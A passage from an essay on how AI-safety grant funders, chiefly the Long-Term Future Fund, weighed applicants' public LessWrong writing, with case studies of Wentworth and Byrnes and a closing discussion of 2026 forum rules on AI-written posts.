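The grants' results are part of the evidence on whether private contact led to worse grants than public writing did. Sempere examined the fund's 2018 and 2019 grantees in 2021, at the suggestion of Gooen, who had himself received $70,000 in the April round. Sempere researched each project using publicly available information, without contacting the grantees, and consulted few other people. Outside help would have raised the cost considerably, and he and Gooen wanted to see how much he could find out without it.

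This method suits people who publish regularly, because a reviewer can find and assess their work in minutes. A search may turn up almost nothing from a grantee who spent the year learning mathematics, advising colleagues or writing notes for MIRI, even if the year went well. Any comparison based on such ratings would therefore tend to make grants to public writers look better than grants to people like Kunapuli or Flexman.

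Sempere withheld most of his ratings because he worried that a bad public review would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and because his judgements were speculative and some might be wrong. As a result, nobody else can sort the ratings by how each grantee came to the fund's attention.

In a rougher check, a commenter on the EA Forum looked up about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the fund and found that at least 14 were now doing clearly relevant work. The commenter spent no more than 20 minutes on the search and did not record which grantees had written in public before applying.

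## John Wentworth, and researchers who publish before they apply

John Wentworth was the first of the five LessWrong writers the reader had named under the August 2019 report. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,000 in its next round, that November. He was the only one of the five among the round's 15 recipients.

Wentworth wanted to build a theory of abstraction that would explain how a short description of a complicated system can leave out most of the detail and still support correct predictions. He meant to apply it to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. He planned to work with real systems to find his mistakes quickly.

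Habryka kept the November write-ups to a few sentences each because the managers were busy with restructuring and fundraising. Wentworth had attended MIRI's summer fellowship, where he proposed research directions that excited MIRI researchers, and several alignment researchers had given him strong testimonials. He also posted his ideas very actively on the AI Alignment Forum. Several top researchers had replied with substantive, positive comments, which Habryka called one of the main reasons for the grant.

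So Habryka was considering the replies to Wentworth's posts as well as the posts themselves. For Turner, he had relied on the opinions of unnamed researchers, but anyone could read what researchers thought of Wentworth's ideas in the comments on his posts.

Another grant in the same round suggests that Wentworth might have received the money even without his public writing. Daniel Demski also got $30,000, for research on the theory of agents. He had attended MIRI's summer fellowship twice, researchers were excited about his ideas, and people he had worked with at MIRI spoke well of him. Habryka didn't mention any public posts by Demski. Habryka also recommended $10,000 for Joe Collman, who was studying AI safety, mostly because of referrals and testimonials. Public writing counted for more with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who received $19,000 to work out how people can quickly find their way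 in unfamiliar fields. Habryka cited her long record of writing online and her research for clients, but didn't mention a referral.

### Wentworth's advice to newcomers

Two years later, Wentworth explained in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) how others could do the same. He had never been to graduate school. He had left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and tried several things before settling on alignment. By the time he wrote the post, he had received a few grants from the fund and expected to earn about $90,000 that year.

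In his advice on grants, Wentworth summarized what he called a rough model from Habryka. Under that model, applicants for alignment research usually needed one of three things: an application that clearly showed they understood the problem and had a real research strategy, a reference from someone the fund's managers knew and trusted, or online material, such as LessWrong posts, that showed the same understanding. Few people managed to show this in the application alone, and newcomers rarely had references, so Wentworth told them that writing online was "probably your main path". He warned that his advice was speculative and that nobody at the fund had endorsed it.

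Wentworth advised researchers to begin by asking what the most important problems in the field are and how they are going to solve them. He guessed that a large majority of people who could answer clearly did get paid. They should then write about how they really arrived at their strategy, including the hunches behind it, and put examples before the abstract argument, because even readers with technical training often skip dense mathematics.

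Wentworth expected this writing to help with the other two routes as well. Researchers who post and comment gradually meet people, some of whom may later vouch for them, and learn from feedback how to explain their work in an application. He wrote that experienced researchers ignore most posts but are much more likely to respond to someone who messages them to ask. After all this, the application took him about a day. Habryka had told him that he wished applicants would "just pretend they're writing me an email" about their plans.

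As may have happened with Turner, a testimonial can therefore rest on posts even when the fund's write-up mentions only the testimonial.

Wentworth had another reason besides money for recommending all this writing. He compared alignment to the study of light before Newton, when researchers had no common methods and each had to build the subject from scratch. He argued that people in such a field have to explain their whole way of thinking before anyone can use their results.

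The post reached many people who were considering the field. Announcements for at least three rounds of the mentoring programme MATS link to it, the latest from March 2025. *Some advice on independent research* later cited Wentworth as a very good example of someone who could persuade funders to back an agenda no existing institution was pursuing. It is harder to show that his advice changed what people did. One LessWrong user who reviewed the post thought it seemed right but wanted a review from someone who had started out by following it.

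### Writers the fund turned down

Steven Byrnes, another of the five, had been posting for about a year when he applied, and the fund rejected him. He had taken up alignment as a hobby around March 2019, hoping to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He blogged about some original ideas, which turned out to be bad, and then about better ones. Around June 2020 he began looking for money to do the work full-time. He explained in a comment on *Some advice on independent research* that he did not want to move to another city and that few organisations would hire remote workers.

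The fund told Byrnes exactly what he was missing, but he had little time to act on the advice. Meanwhile, his application was circulating among other funders, and one offered him a grant a few months later. His posts may have helped, though he did not say so.

The writer from the reader's list who had applied once without much effort said he had done so before publishing much. He had no references and almost no public posts when the fund turned him down. He hadn't needed the money much and had said so on the form. He was about to apply again, seriously this time, with posts but still without references.

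He wrote slowly and found it laborious, but posting was one of the best ways for him to get good feedback. He had not started doing it to impress a funder. He guessed that people who post online are slightly more isolated than others, since someone with knowledgeable colleagues can talk to them instead. He thought this might be why they lack references. If he was right, a fund that reads forums will find people it would not find through referrals. He was not among November's recipients, and it is unclear whether he sent the second application.

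Some people have a reason not to publish. One newcomer interested in Wentworth's work on abstraction understood that funders need visible evidence of skill and that the usual advice was to post, but worried that a good idea about alignment could also help developers build more powerful AI. A funder who relies on posts will overlook people who keep quiet for that reason, and they may be among the more careful applicants.

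None of these accounts shows that the prospect of a grant made anyone start writing. Wentworth was posting on LessWrong before he left his job in late 2018, and Byrnes took up his hobby the month before Habryka published his long explanations in April 2019. That motive is more plausible for people who arrived after 2021, by which time Wentworth had explained the connection between posts and money.

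### Writing for the person who decides

Habryka raised a related worry in the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 report, where he discussed whether to list projects he would like to see. He was not sure he wanted people "to optimize too much for what I am excited about", and he thought the existing mix of his interests and applicants' own ideas was decent. The same worry applies to posts. A newcomer who knows that Habryka values conceptual clarification may write about that instead of a subject they understand better.

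Zvi Mowshowitz's *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* shows how strong such incentives can be at another funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and others, on the advice of a changing group of recommenders. Mowshowitz, a blogger, recalls first serving as a recommender in 2021. Habryka was also a recommender in that round, which gave out $9.6 million.

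After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz listed ten things that would get an organisation more money, and stressed that they were not what he wanted organisations to do. They included asking for a lot, telling a story that fitted the recommenders' existing ideas of useful work, and associating with insiders without creating an obvious conflict of interest.

The advice to ask for a lot followed from the arithmetic. For each applicant, a recommender entered the value of the first dollar and the total beyond which more money would be useless. Unless the recommender changed the curve, the software assumed that the value of each extra dollar fell in a straight line between those points. An organisation that needed $200,000 and said so would probably get less. If it could explain believably how it would spend $400,000, it had a good chance of getting at least $200,000.

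Mowshowitz's list concerned organisations and their applications, so it is only indirect evidence about individuals who post on forums. Money was also so plentiful in 2021 that he thought any recommender given the whole sum would have returned a substantial part of it, and an applicant mostly had to avoid looking incompetent, harmful or strange. In 2024 he saw many great opportunities where he had seen few before, so an acceptable application may no longer have been enough.

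He still favoured publishing how the process worked, because otherwise only insiders would know the rules. That is a good defence of Habryka's long write-ups. Strangers could learn from them some of what his acquaintances could learn in conversation, though they could also learn what to write to appeal to him. Looking at a long record reduces that problem somewhat, since an applicant who starts posting for the money has to keep it up for months in front of people who know the subject.

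### What funders asked for after 2019

Evan Hubinger, who had been on the reader's list, later evaluated applicants himself. By 2021 he was writing the fund's reports with Habryka, and *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) lists him as an author. His posts were probably not his only recommendation, because a commenter in 2019 believed he was already working at OpenAI.

The Long-Term Future Fund was also growing fast. According to its *May 2021* (2021), it had spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021. It soon replaced its separate rounds with rolling applications. With more applicants, the fund had more posts to read, and outsiders found it harder to know whether anyone was reading them. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund's departing chair wrote that the wider community had fairly little insight into how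 it now operated.

Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts applications from individuals but is mainly looking for founders. EA Funds argues that the field will soon have more money than its organisations can use, and plans grants typically below $150,000. It did not mention applicants' public writing when it announced the fund. It has promised quarterly reports explaining some of its grants, with the first due before the end of 2026. These should show more clearly how the new team judges applicants.

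Habryka's own platform, Lightcone Commons, leaves more room for his old approach. Its evaluators can recommend any organisation in the world, so visible work can attract money without an application. But Habryka's team acknowledges that there are very few reliable ways to tell good grants from bad ones, and even fewer that are hard to game.

Other funders in 2026 differ in how much they ask of applicants. The Astralis Foundation offers about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, and says the first application should take less than an hour. A form that short limits what an evaluator can learn, so an applicant's earlier work becomes more useful. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gives priority to projects whose members want to be active in person at its hubs in San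 Francisco or Berlin, which would not have suited Byrnes.

Mentored programmes are another way into the field. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists programmes for people outside the usual academic and company pipelines, most of which state that applicants need neither a PhD nor earlier machine learning publications. They pay participants or cover their costs, and participants finish with work to show and mentors who can act as referees.

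Wentworth already had evidence from both such a programme and his posts in 2019, so programmes have not simply replaced posts. Programmes have limited places and short application windows, which often open only once or twice a year, while anyone can submit a post on any day.

### When a model can write the post

Posts are also easier to produce than they were in 2019, because AI systems can now write fluent ones. LessWrong responded in 2026 by requiring authors to put AI-written text in labelled blocks. The rule also covers text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised, but not text it only lightly edited. Software rejects posts that look too much like unlabelled AI writing, even from established users.

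The LessWrong team mainly argued that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. If someone asks why the author is so sure of a claim, the author should not discover that a model added the confidence. A commenter called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work" that AI greatly weakens or destroys. Habryka found Turner's reviews useful for a similar reason, since he could assume that the effort and reasoning in them were Turner's.

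The rule only partly protects that inference. LessWrong lets authors use facts, arguments and examples developed with a model's help, as long as they write the words themselves. An applicant can therefore ask a model for a research idea and restate it in plain prose without breaking the rule. That may be fine for a reader who wants to know the author's views, but a fund manager also needs to know whether the author could have found the idea or noticed a flaw in it.

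Heavy use of AI does not mean the thinking is poor, either. Neel Nanda, an established alignment researcher, told the LessWrong team that he often dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose and then edits the result. He feared he would have to label several of his popular posts. The team replied that the posts were fine, and its detector had scored them zero. Another user objected that the labeling rule would make writing harder for non-native English speakers, some of whom use models to translate their ideas.

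The EA Forum (2026) first relied on authors to disclose their use of AI. Some who had hardly used it added needless disclaimers, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. Since July 2026 the site has been testing automatic labels based on a detector that its moderators found remarkably accurate. An earlier version of the policy had complained of posts that looked like good work but contained a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas at most. Those posts wasted the time of readers who took them for good work, and a fund manager skimming hundreds of applicants could easily make the same mistake.

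The change is hardest on newcomers. Wentworth's posts from 2019 are still good evidence that he could reason and write without AI help, because no model of the time could have produced them. Someone who starts posting in 2026 can't provide the same evidence, even if they do the work honestly. A manager could ask the newcomer to defend a post in conversation or to work through a new problem with a researcher, but either would take up the hours that managers used to save by reading posts.
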